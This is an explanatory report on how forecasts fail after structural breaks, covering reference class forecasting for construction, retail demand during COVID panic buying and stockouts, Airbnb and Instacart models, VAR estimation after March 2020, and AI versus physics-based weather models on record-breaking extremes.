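Material prices, then, gave the clearer early signal of highway costs, but labour shortages may still have done substantial harm. The data covered only 14 years of quarterly figures, and Liu and colleagues differenced the earnings series twice to remove its trend, which also removes most of any slow rise in wages. A shortage of workers can also delay a project without raising recorded wages, if a contractor waits for a crew instead of paying more for one. None of these studies measures how many days of delay came from missing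 workers and how many from missing steel.

### How reference class forecasting works

Price indices describe a whole industry. To forecast the cost or duration of a single project, several governments use reference class forecasting, which starts from the outcomes of similar completed projects. It is based on an argument by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that planners are too optimistic because they focus on the details of their own plan (the "inside view") and neglect how similar plans turned out (the "outside view"). Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, and his colleagues turned this idea into a method for transport projects. The UK made it compulsory for cost estimates in government-sponsored transport proposals, and Denmark soon did the same.

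Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a report for the UK transport department, applies the method as follows:

1. Collect completed projects of the same type, at least 20 of them.
2. For each project, divide the actual cost by the estimated cost and subtract 1. This is the overrun. The estimate excludes any reserve for risk, and both costs must be in the prices of the same year.
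3. Sort the overruns from smallest to largest.
4. Decide how much risk of going over budget is acceptable, read off the matching overrun and add that percentage to the new project's estimate.

The table gives some of the resulting figures for estimates made at the final decision to build.

| Type of project | Projects | Years covered | Median overrun | 80% of projects had an overrun of at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
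| Rail | 355 | 1964–2011 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 1954–2019 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 1927–2016 | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 1851–2017 | 13% | 84% |

A railway estimated to cost £100 million would need a budget of £119 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance. Schedules can be adjusted the same way. The median rail project took 20% longer than planned, so a five-year plan becomes six years.

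### The method's record and its critics

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method. The reviewers include a past co-author of Flyvbjerg's and one of the method's critics, Jeffrey Pinto. Most of the comparisons they describe favour the method. For example, it improved on conventional cost estimates for 420 Turkish public buildings, although simple regression did better once the designs were complete. *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects' Costs* also found that reference class forecasting was one of two methods whose forecasts were generally closest to the final cost.

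Other results in the review are less favourable. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for the method, since existing estimates were already fairly accurate. A long case study of a Danish megaproject found that the method did not improve the estimates. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, using the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. All of these projects predate the pandemic, so the results don't show how well an old reference class forecasts projects in a new regime.

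The main dispute is about why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg emphasises optimism and, in some cases, deliberate underestimates by people who want a project approved. Peter Love and his colleagues argue that complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error explain more. They point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that teams, not individuals, estimate the cost of most large projects. Pinto objects that the method corrects for the size of past overruns without accounting for their causes.

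This dispute affects whether an old reference class is still useful after a break. If overruns come mostly from human optimism, which a steel shortage does not change, the old class should remain a reasonable guide. If they come mostly from prices, deliveries and the supply of workers, the class goes out of date when those change. Both causes could matter, in which case the old class still corrects for optimism but leaves out the effect of the new conditions.

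Critics also say that the method confuses risk, which past frequencies can measure, with uncertainty about events that nobody foresaw. Flyvbjerg's side replies that a large sample of past projects already includes such surprises. The reply has some force, because the rail projects go back to 1964 and some of them must have been under way during the oil crises of the 1970s. But the sample gives only the average frequency of shocks over several decades. Suppose one project in ten faced a severe shortage and overran by 80%, while the rest overran by 20%. The median overrun is 20%, which is a fair forecast for a project in an unknown future year but too low for one that starts during a shortage.

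Cantarelli and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when outside changes in material prices cause the overrun. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding suitable, stable data rather than to a flaw in the method. In principle they are right, since a class of projects from the shortage would give an accurate forecast, but early in a shortage no such projects have finished.

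### When prices and delivery times have changed

A jump in construction prices can appear as a cost overrun even after the method adjusts for inflation. Oxford Global Projects converts costs to the same year's prices with the GDP deflator, which measures inflation across the whole economy. Suppose a railway is estimated at £100 million, and by the time it opens general prices have risen by 10% and construction prices by 30%. If everything else goes to plan, it costs £130 million, or £118 million in the original prices. This counts as an 18% overrun, caused entirely by construction prices rising faster than general prices.

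If the builders were also as optimistic as usual, adding the typical 19% brings the cost to about £141 million in the original prices. A reference class from years when construction prices rose in line with the rest of the economy would have given £119 million. The consultancy developed a separate reference class for construction cost inflation, which can narrow this gap if the past includes comparable price rises.

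When deliveries slow down, the error in a forecast of construction time depends on whether the planner has updated the delivery times in the schedule. Suppose a project is planned to take 500 days and the typical overrun is 20%, so the forecast is 600 days. A shortage then adds 100 days to the wait for steel, and the project will take about 700 days. If the planner keeps the old delivery times, the forecast is about 100 days too short. If the planner first adds the wait to the schedule, the forecast becomes 1.2 × 600 = 720 days, about 20 days too long. An old reference class can therefore still be useful if the plan uses current delivery times. The same applies to labour, provided the planner knows how long it now takes to find a crew.

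### Why project data react late

A price index shows a shock within months, but project outcomes can take years to be known. The rail projects in the 2020 report, for example, end in 2011. The first outcomes after a shock are also misleading, because the projects that finish first are the least delayed.

Suppose a contractor's 30 pre-pandemic projects finished three months late on average. In January 2020 the contractor starts ten more, each planned to take a year. Because of the shortages, they finish 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 months late, an average of 11 months. The contractor uses a simple model that forecasts the average delay of all finished projects.

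| Date of refit | New projects finished | Average delay of those projects | Model's forecast, with the 30 old projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2021 | 3 of 10 | 4 months | 3.1 months |
| End of December 2021 | 6 of 10 | 7 months | 3.7 months |
| End of August 2022 | 10 of 10 | 11 months | 5.0 months |

In June 2021, a year and a half after the projects began, the refitted model still forecasts a delay of about three months. The 30 old projects outweigh the new ones, but dropping them would raise the forecast only to four months, because the seven slowest new projects are unfinished and so missing from the data. Even with a thousand new projects and the same spread of delays, the finished ones would still average four months. nPlan's comparison dates from January 2022, so its figure for the pandemic era may also be too low because the slowest projects had not finished.

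The unfinished projects also contain information. In June 2021, seven of the ten were already at least six months late, so three months was far too low. By the end of 2021, the contractor knew that six projects had finished 2 to 12 months late and that the other four would be more than 12 months late. The median delay for all ten therefore had to be 11 months, halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest delays of 10 and 12 months. The median for the six finished projects was only 7 months. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, extends this reasoning to models with many inputs.

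Parts of a project also finish before the whole, so a contractor can compare planned and actual dates for steel deliveries in the first months of a shortage. These records show that conditions have changed, but they don't show how late the project will finish, because a late delivery may delay nothing else or may delay everything.

Late data cause a different error once a shock has passed. Projects that began in 2020 overran partly because prices rose while they were under way. The estimate for a project that starts after prices have levelled off already includes the higher prices, so adding the overruns of the 2020 projects would count the same increase twice. US highway costs had roughly levelled off by the end of 2025, but Eno Transportation Weekly expected the next two updates to show large increases for diesel and asphalt because the Iran war had pushed up the price of oil.

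## What happened to forecasts of demand, deliveries and employment?

Sales data arrive within days, so a manufacturer learns much sooner than a builder that its forecasts have failed. In *The Limits of Analytics During Black Swan Events*, Kaminski (2021) studied statistical demand forecasts using simulations and a case study of a global manufacturer during the pandemic. In some cases demand shifted by more than 60% and forecast error rose by 500%.

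For example, suppose a product sells about 100 units a week and forecasts usually miss by 10. If demand falls to 40 and the forecast stays at 100, the miss is 60 units, six times the usual one. As a percentage of actual sales, the error rises about fifteenfold, from about 10% to 150%, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the error measure. The forecast fails because demand no longer follows the past level, trend and seasonal pattern on which the forecast is based.

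Kaminski adds that existing inventory models became irrelevant and planning systems stopped working. Inventory models use past forecast errors to set the safety stock, the extra stock a firm holds in case demand exceeds the forecast. Suppose a firm forecasts demand of 100 units a week, and its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. A safety stock of 16 units is then enough in 95% of weeks. If the standard deviation rises to 60, the same safety stock runs out in about 39% of weeks. If demand instead drops to 40 units a week, the stock the firm expected to last about a week will last almost three.

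Past errors can also be misleading after a shock. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), a study of safety stock, points out that the record may include errors from a temporary disruption. If eleven of a firm's last twelve weekly errors are 10 units and one is 60, their typical size (the square root of the average squared error) is about 20, compared with 10 if the unusual week is left out. Safety stock based on this figure therefore doubles until that week drops out of the record.

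### Panic buying in supermarkets

The best retail figures come from a Dutch supermarket chain with more than a fifth of the market. In *How did COVID-19 change what people buy*, Zuokas, Gul and Lim (2022) fitted four standard time-series models to the chain's sales in 150 product categories up to just before the pandemic, then averaged the four forecasts. They interpret the gap between actual and forecast sales as the effect of the pandemic, but it is also the error the chain would have made by relying on these models.

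During the panic buying of 11 to 24 March 2020, total sales were 30.6% above the forecast. For the rest of the period studied, they were 5.4% above it, but the errors in single categories were much larger. Hand soap sold about 9.2 times its usual amount in the panic weeks and stayed about 83% above the forecast afterwards. Candles sold 41% more than forecast for the rest of 2020. With the schools closed, snack bars sold about 30% less than forecast in April. Because these errors partly cancel in the total, a shop can have too many snack bars and no soap even when the error in total sales is small.

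The soap forecast had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 89%, only about twice the 43% for snack bars, because MAPE understates errors when sales exceed the forecast.

The data also made the shock look smaller, because the models used four-week periods and the panic filled only the second half of one. Zuokas and colleagues assigned all of that period's excess to the two panic weeks, which is reasonable, but the excess over the full four weeks was only about 15%.

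In the four weeks before the lockdown of 23 March 2020, British shoppers bought over 25% more than a year earlier in 30 of the 138 categories that *Preparing for a pandemic* covers. Soap purchases more than doubled, and purchases of tinned and packet soup rose by 75%. A seasonal naive forecast would have repeated the figures from the same weeks of 2019, so it would have missed by roughly these amounts. In Canada, grocery sales were up 40% in mid-March, according to Delve's *How AI can tame pandemic panic buying*.

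### Why sales during a stockout mislead the next model

Even these figures may understate what people wanted, because nobody can buy soap from an empty shelf. A shop's records show sales, and sales are the smaller of two numbers:

$$\text{sales} = \min(\text{demand},\ \text{stock})$$

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, give the example of a shop that sells 100 units of strawberries and runs out at 11 am, on a day when customers wanted 200. A model trained on those sales treats demand as 100, so the shop orders too little and runs out again.

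Suppose demand for a product jumps from 100 to 200 units a week and stays there. The shop uses the naive forecast, which is last week's sales, and orders 10% more to be safe. It sells 110 units in the first week and 121 in the second, and it doesn't meet demand in full until the eighth. In the early weeks each forecast is only about 9% below sales, although nearly half the demand goes unmet at first. Without the 10% margin, the shop would sell exactly 100 units every week, so its forecasts would match sales and nobody could tell from the sales data that demand had doubled.

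The naive forecast normally adjusts to a location shift in one step, but here the latest value reflects only the size of the last order. Refitting the model more often would not help, because every new observation has the same limitation.

What does help is a record of when the shelf was empty. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese online grocer Dingdong, published 50,000 hourly sales series from 898 of its stores, with a note of whether each product was in stock. The share of products out of stock rises from below 2% after the morning delivery to 26% by 8 pm. Their method first estimates demand for the empty hours:

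$$d_t = s_t\,y_t + (1-s_t)\,\hat{d}_t$$

Here $y_t$ is sales in hour t, and $s_t$ is 1 if the product was in stock and 0 otherwise. A model computes the estimate $\hat{d}_t$ from sales in other hours, discounts, the weather and the calendar. A second model then forecasts the next seven days from the repaired series. This method cut the average underestimate of demand from 7.37% to almost zero and improved accuracy by 2.73%.

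True demand during a stockout can't be observed, so Wang and colleagues tested their demand estimates by hiding sales from hours when the product was in stock. Their data also cover only March to June 2024, when a model could estimate demand for a missing afternoon from many normal ones. During panic buying, a product may be out of stock every afternoon for weeks, and demand in those hours may be unlike any in the data.

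Hoarding raises sales above what people actually use, then lowers them. A household that buys three months' worth of toilet paper in March doesn't use it any faster, and will buy less in April. In the Netherlands, sales of some product categories stayed below forecast for a long time while customers used up what they had. A tariff announced in advance can have the same effect if firms order early to avoid it.

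Fildes, Kolassa and Ma's *Post-script*, an update to their review of retail forecasting, advises retailers to mark store closures, stockouts and the panic purchases leading up to them as uninformative. Forecasters also need outside knowledge to distinguish temporary from lasting changes in the remaining sales. Promotions on olive oil had enormous effects early in the pandemic that probably won't recur, whereas demand for face masks might stay high for years. For many products, planners' judgment replaced the models at first. As of September 2021, Fildes and colleagues had found no published research on how the pandemic affected forecasting at individual retailers. They suspect that the forecasters were too busy to work with academics, which may also be why so few companies' errors are public.

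### When Airbnb's bookings stopped predicting its revenue

Airbnb earns its fees when guests travel, not when they book, so its revenue forecasts depend on both the number of bookings and the lead time between booking and trip. Katz, who leads the company's finance data science, writes in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that before the pandemic, Airbnb's models learned the path from bookings to trips as a single process. This worked while lead times followed a stable pattern. In March 2020 lead times became much shorter. Bookings rose and fell with each lockdown and reopening, and cancellations became far less predictable.

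If nobody cancels, the number of trips in month t is

$$\text{trips}_t = \sum_{k} B_{t-k}\; p_{t-k,\,k}$$

where $B_{t-k}$ is the number of bookings made k months earlier and $p_{t-k,k}$ is the share of those bookings with a lead time of k months. Suppose a company takes 1,000 bookings a month: 30% for the same month, 30% for the next and 40% for the one after. Then a lockdown halves the bookings, and the shares change to 60%, 30% and 10%.

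| | Before | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings made | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Actual trips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 | 500 |
| Trips calculated with the old shares | 1,000 | 850 | 700 | 500 |

In month 1 the number of trips doesn't change, because guests who booked earlier are still travelling and more of the new guests travel at once. A model that uses only past trips would forecast 1,000 for month 3, double the true number. A model that accounts for the fall in bookings but uses the old shares forecasts 150 trips too few in each of the first two months.

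Airbnb responded by forecasting the number of bookings and the pattern of lead times separately, then multiplying them. When a forecast fails, its analysts can now see whether the volume or the timing was wrong. Separating them also revealed that lead times had not gone back to their old pattern by late 2021, although the number of bookings had largely recovered. A model built on the assumption that lead times would return to that pattern would have stayed biased.

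The company first tried to handle the break with dummy variables, inputs that are 1 during an unusual period and 0 otherwise. A separate dummy for each wave of the pandemic fits the past very well, but it has no value for a wave that hasn't happened yet. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, instead treats the break as a gradual move from one set of shares to another:

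$$\text{shift}_t = \Delta \cdot w_t \cdot v$$

The direction v determines which lead times gain share and which lose it, and Δ is the size of the full move. The weight $w_t$ rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 before the break towards 1 as the move nears completion. The model estimates all three from the data. It applies the shift to logarithms of the ratios between shares, which keeps every forecast share positive and the total at 100%.

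Katz tested three versions on monthly data from four world regions, with lead times sorted into ten groups. The table shows results for 28 one-month-ahead forecasts made from July 2020 to January 2021. Aitchison distance measures error using the ratios between shares, so errors in the small groups also count.

| Version | Average error per share | Aitchison distance | Outcomes inside the 80% range |
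|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 2.3 percentage points | 1.209 | 53.6% |
| Sudden step in March 2020 | 1.9 points | 0.932 | 66.1% |
| Gradual shift | 1.7 points | 0.921 | 79.6% |

Measured by Aitchison distance, a single dummy variable for the break provided nearly all of the improvement in the central forecast. Modelling the break as a gradual shift mainly improved the forecast ranges. Three and six months ahead, the model with the dummy had the lower Aitchison distance, but its 80% ranges contained only 56% to 58% of outcomes, compared with 75% for the gradual version.

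The test began four months after the break, because the model needs data from the new period, and Katz supplied the date of the break by hand. The test therefore can't show how anyone could have forecast lead times in March or April 2020. The errors are in forecasts of lead-time shares; errors in revenue forecasts would also depend on the number of bookings and cancellations.

The gradual version also assumes that the change goes in one direction. Stays of 28 nights or more did not fit that assumption, because they jumped in mid-2020 and then partly fell back. In a second test, on lengths of stay, the simple dummy gave slightly better forecast ranges and was more accurate in the region with the strongest reversal.

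### Unemployment in spring 2020

US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March 2020, about seven times its typical monthly change. In April it rose by another 10 points to 14.7%. Existing models had been fitted to data that contained nothing close to this. Economists also faced the less obvious problem of how to fit their models afterwards.

Suppose an analyst predicts each month's change in unemployment from the previous month's. In 375 ordinary months the changes are about 0.1 points in size and unrelated to each other, so the true coefficient is zero. Then the analyst adds March and April 2020. The least-squares estimate becomes

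$$b = \frac{0.7 \times 10}{375 \times 0.1^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 1.65$$

With this coefficient, the model predicts that every rise in unemployment will be followed by a larger one. It forecasts a further rise of 16.5 points in May, which would take unemployment to about 31%, but unemployment actually fell. One pair of months outweighed 31 years of data because least squares uses squares and products of the changes, so a change 100 times the usual size has an enormous influence on the coefficient.

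Macroeconomists mostly use a larger version of this model, the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series at once from the past values of all of them. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) fitted one to monthly US data on unemployment, employment, consumer spending and prices from the end of 1988 to May 2020. When they treated March to May 2020 like any other months, the estimated response to a rise in unemployment exploded and the forecasts became unreasonable.

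Their remedy is to let the size of the shocks change while the relations between the series stay the same:

$$y_t = C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ contains the month's values of all the series, C and the B's are the coefficients, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock of ordinary size. The factor $s_t$ is 1 through February 2020, and its values for March, April and May, estimated from the data, are about 17, 70 and 20. Dividing both sides of the equation by $s_t$ leaves a model with ordinary shocks, which an analyst can fit in the usual way. April's squared error then gets 1/70², or about 1/4,900, of the weight it would otherwise have.

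Dropping the three months is simpler and amounts to making $s_t$ infinite. Lenza and Primiceri found that this gave almost the same coefficients as their method, and broadly similar central forecasts. The ranges differed, because a model that ends in February 2020 has no evidence that shocks have grown. In their version, $s_t$ declines gradually after May:

$$s_{\text{May}+j} = 1 + (s_{\text{May}} - 1)\,\rho^{\,j}$$

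If ρ is 0.8, the value Lenza and Primiceri considered most likely, shocks in December 2020 are still five times their normal size, so a range of plus or minus 0.2 points for the next month widens to plus or minus 1 point. But the data to May 2020 contained no information about ρ, so the width of the later ranges depended on judgment. The 2020 paper concludes that dropping the pandemic months "vastly underestimates uncertainty". *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), the journal version, states only that dropping them "may" underestimate it.

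Wide ranges were needed. Lenza and Primiceri based their forecasts of the other series on the June 2020 Blue Chip consensus, in which professional forecasters expected unemployment to fall to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% by the end of 2021. The official rate was 6.7% in December 2020 and 3.9% a year later, so the consensus was too high by 2.3 and then 3.1 percentage points.

Economists disagree about how much of the pandemic data to keep. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song recommended leaving out March to June 2020, and reported that forecasts made after those extreme months were about as good as those from before the pandemic. Cascaldi-Garcia, in *Pandemic Priors*, estimates from the data how heavily to discount these months, and finds it best to ignore most, but not all, of their signal.

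All of these methods work only if the old relations between economic variables still hold. Lenza and Primiceri wrote that it was too early to tell whether they did. US data gave some reason to doubt it. In April 2020, payroll employment fell by about 15% while real income rose by about 12%, largely because of government relief payments. If the relations have changed for good, giving the new months almost no weight discards the only evidence of the change.

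### Deliveries, in 2020 and in later shortages

The grocery delivery company Instacart sends people to collect orders from shops it doesn't own, so it has to predict whether each item will be on the shelf. Starting in mid-March 2020, its metric for checking these predictions fell from 93% to 61% (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). If the metric is the share of correct predictions, errors rose from 7 in 100 to 39. The model had learned from several weeks of reports on which items were found, mostly from before the panic buying.

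Instacart cut the training data to at most ten days and updated its predictions hourly instead of every three hours. By June the metric was back to about 85%, still below its old level. Shelves were also filling up again by then, so the recovery can't all be credited to the changes in the model.

Instacart later added a faster correction because, it explains, its models need many observations before they adapt. It adjusts the cutoff that decides which items customers can order. Suppose the app normally offers items with at least a 70% estimated chance of being in stock, but during a shortage, items rated at 80% are in stock only half the time. Raising the cutoff to 90% removes them at once, without retraining, but also hides items that are still on the shelf. Instacart can set separate cutoffs for each retailer, location and type of product.

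Cancellations due to missing items rose again, though on a smaller scale, during later floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons. Cancellations don't directly measure forecast error, because an item can sell out after a good prediction. But the increases suggest that the system still could not predict new shortages, even after operating through the pandemic.

One supply forecast from early 2020 did prove accurate. In February, David Simchi-Levi of MIT and a colleague predicted that the disruption of supply chains would peak in mid-March and force thousands of companies to slow or stop production in the US and Europe. Reports from the week of 16 March described widespread shutdowns, according to the Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026). The forecast drew on the idea of time to survive, which is how long a company can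 keep meeting demand after a supplier stops. If a supplier closes on 25 January and the parts in warehouses and at sea last seven weeks, the factory has to stop on 14 March. This calculation requires up-to-date figures for stocks and shipments, but no data from earlier pandemics. However, many factories closed that week to protect their workers from infection, so the timing alone doesn't show that they had run out of parts.

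Companies can also rely less on long-range forecasts. VCU News' *Short-term, agile planning proved to be best approach* describes a study of one firm whose demand surged in March 2020. The study found that changing how often the firm planned and how far ahead it forecast did more to keep the business running than rearranging its resources.

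## Can weather models trained on the past forecast record-breaking weather?

A record-breaking heatwave is a cleaner test of extrapolation than a pandemic, because the laws of physics stay the same and only the conditions are new. It is a covariate shift into a range with no local precedent. Such shifts are becoming common, and land areas now set heat records several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

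A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis, and solves the equations of motion step by step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading one. The studies below use two versions of it. HRES is a single high-resolution forecast, and IFS-ENS is an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of the 50 reach 40°C, the forecast probability of reaching that temperature is 20%.

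An AI weather model is a neural network trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with one fixed version of a physics-based model. Most developers use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, from 1979 onwards. Typically the network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours after a given state x, and forecasts further ahead by using its own output as the next input:

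$$\hat{x}_{t+6} = M(x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+12} = M(\hat{x}_{t+6})$$

The equations of motion are the same at 41°C as at 39°C, but if a network's training data for a place stop at 40°C, what it learned from them may not hold at 41°C.

### The case against the AI models

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the physics-based model HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The records to beat were the highest and lowest ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, land outside the Antarctic had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for thousands of heat records because each cell and time counts separately.

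Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all land data for 2020. But HRES was better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank after about five days.

The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts of those that occurred were too mild. The more an event exceeded the old record, the larger the error, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the local maximum. HRES had much less of this bias. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the data for 2018 and concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected AI ensembles to have it too, because these learn from the same data.

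### Why squared error mutes extremes

Suppose a town's July record is 40°C, and a certain weather pattern has occurred there on 100 July days. On 20 of them a hot wind arrived and the temperature reached 42°C. On the other 80 it reached 37°C. Nothing measurable five days earlier distinguishes the two cases. A model trained to minimise squared error has to find the single forecast f that minimises

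$$0.2\,(42-f)^2 + 0.8\,(37-f)^2$$

The model forecasts the average, 38°C, so it never forecasts a record. Records occur on 20 days, and its forecast is 4 degrees too low on each of them. These errors are not evidence of whether the model can extrapolate, since they could occur even if its training data were full of 42°C days.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing GraphCast and similar models with HRES is unfair. These models estimate an average, whereas HRES computes one possible course of the weather, which can include an extreme such as a 42°C day.

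An error that grows with the size of the record doesn't prove that there is a cap either. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect forecast of the average is too low, on average, on days selected because they were extreme. Stricter selection never makes this error smaller. For example, if the forecast is 39°C and outcomes follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2°C, days above 40°C average 41.3°C, so the forecast is 2.3°C too low on those days. Days above 42°C average 42.9°C, so the forecast is 3.9°C too low.

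Averaging explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on them. Suppose a physics-based model forecast 42°C on 20 of the 100 days and 37°C on the rest, without any information about which days would be hot. On the 20 record days, it would forecast 42°C about four times and 37°C about 16 times, for an average of 38°C, the same as the AI model's forecast. To do better on record days, HRES must have had more information about when records would fall, forecast too many of them, or been scored against data that was easier to match.

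### The forecaster's dilemma

The table compares four ways of forecasting the 100 July days. A miss is a record that the forecast didn't predict, and a false alarm is a predicted record that didn't occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. Lower is better for every score.

| Forecast | Misses | False alarms | Squared error, record days only | Squared error, all days | Brier score |
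|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38°C every day | 20 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 42°C every day | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 42°C on 20 days picked at random, otherwise 37°C | 16 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 0.32 |
| A 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 37°C | – | – | – | – | 0.16 |

If only record days count, a forecast of 42°C every day scores best, but it is useless as a warning. Scoring only the extreme events that happened rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Over all 100 days, this forecast comes last, and the honest probability has the best Brier score.

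Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they counted false alarms as well as misses, and compared errors on events that both HRES and an AI model had forecast as records. HRES still performed better in these tests.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with 2022 data. Their team includes the lead author of the original study. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora, and graded all four against the same analysis. HRES missed 47% of heat records, while the AI models missed 70% to 82%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast were false alarms, compared with 29% to 50% for the AI models. HRES forecast about 1.5 heat records for each one that occurred, while the AI models forecast 0.4 to 0.6.

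Scored on record days only, HRES generally won again. Biegert and colleagues then used a squared error weighted towards extremes, which covers all days but ignores differences below the record. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a record of 40°C, it is

$$(y-40)_+^2 - (x-40)_+^2 - 2\,(y-x)\,(x-40)_+$$

where $(z)_+$ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. By this score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. However, the score has a bias of its own. A forecast of 38°C on a 42°C day scores 4, while a forecast of 42°C on a 38°C day scores 12, so a false alarm costs three times as much as an equally large miss. A health service preparing for a heatwave might well want the opposite.

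In a third comparison, they converted each model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method, which corrects any tendency to forecast too high or too low. Most of the differences between models then shrank, so the forecasts contained roughly similar information about coming records, with Pangu-Weather's generally the weakest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used this approach earlier and found that the AI models had more potential than HRES in most cases. The result shows only potential because the method fits its correction to the same cases it is tested on, which a working forecaster can't do.

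### Two versions of the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with either ERA5 or the analysis that HRES starts from. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model with a resolution of about 31 km, while the HRES analysis for 2022 comes from a newer version with a resolution of about 9 km. The two datasets often show different records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

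In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues graded the AI models against ERA5 but graded HRES against its own analysis. This common convention is meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between datasets. But they had selected the records from ERA5, and the HRES analysis was slightly less extreme on those occasions, so HRES had less extreme values to predict.

Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of forecasts made two days ahead, for records selected from ERA5.

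| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, the ranking depends on which dataset is used to grade the forecasts. Every AI model beats HRES when graded against ERA5 but loses to it when graded against HRES's own analysis. The original study also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for live use, grading all of them against the HRES analysis, and HRES won. That is a fairer test, but the same system produces both the HRES forecasts and that analysis.

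For wind, HRES has the smallest error on either dataset, so the original finding holds up better. Some of this advantage could still come from HRES exaggerating wind speeds. Two days ahead, it forecast 4,438 wind records, compared with 2,676 in ERA5 and fewer than 1,400 forecast by each AI model. However, the HRES analysis had 5,096 records, more than HRES forecast.

### Ensembles and the records of 2022

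An AI ensemble avoids the problem of averages because its developers train it to produce a range of possible outcomes. Two studies from October 2026 compared such ensembles with IFS-ENS on the record-breaking weather of 2022.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of an earlier Google model. The models' training data ended between 2018 and 2021, so 2022 was new to all of them. They forecast temperature and wind over land 2, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead, and the records to beat came from ERA5 for 1979–2021. The main score was a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. For a heat record of 40°C it is

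$$\int_{40}^{\infty}\left[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and the second term is 1 if the actual temperature y is at most z and 0 otherwise. In the July example, the forecast with a 20% chance of 42°C scores 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 on a record day and 0.2² × 2 = 0.08 on any other day, an average of 0.32. Forecasting 42°C with certainty averages 1.6, and forecasting 38°C with certainty averages 0.4. The score penalizes both misses and false alarms, and its average is best when the forecast gives the true probability.

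The table compares the AI ensembles' scores with that of IFS-ENS, using ERA5 as the truth. A "deep" record beats the old one by more than two standard deviations of that month's yearly extremes.

| | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, 2 days ahead | 18–34% better | 34–41% better | Three models 16–19% better, GenCast-mini 29% worse |
| All records, 10 days ahead | 2–10% better | 9–17% better | Three models better, GenCast-mini worse |
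| Deep records, 2 days ahead | 55–62% better | 20–42% better | Three models better, GenCast-mini 37% worse |
| Deep records, 10 days ahead | 26–46% better | Three models better, U-Cast 4% worse | ArchesWeatherGen better, the others worse |

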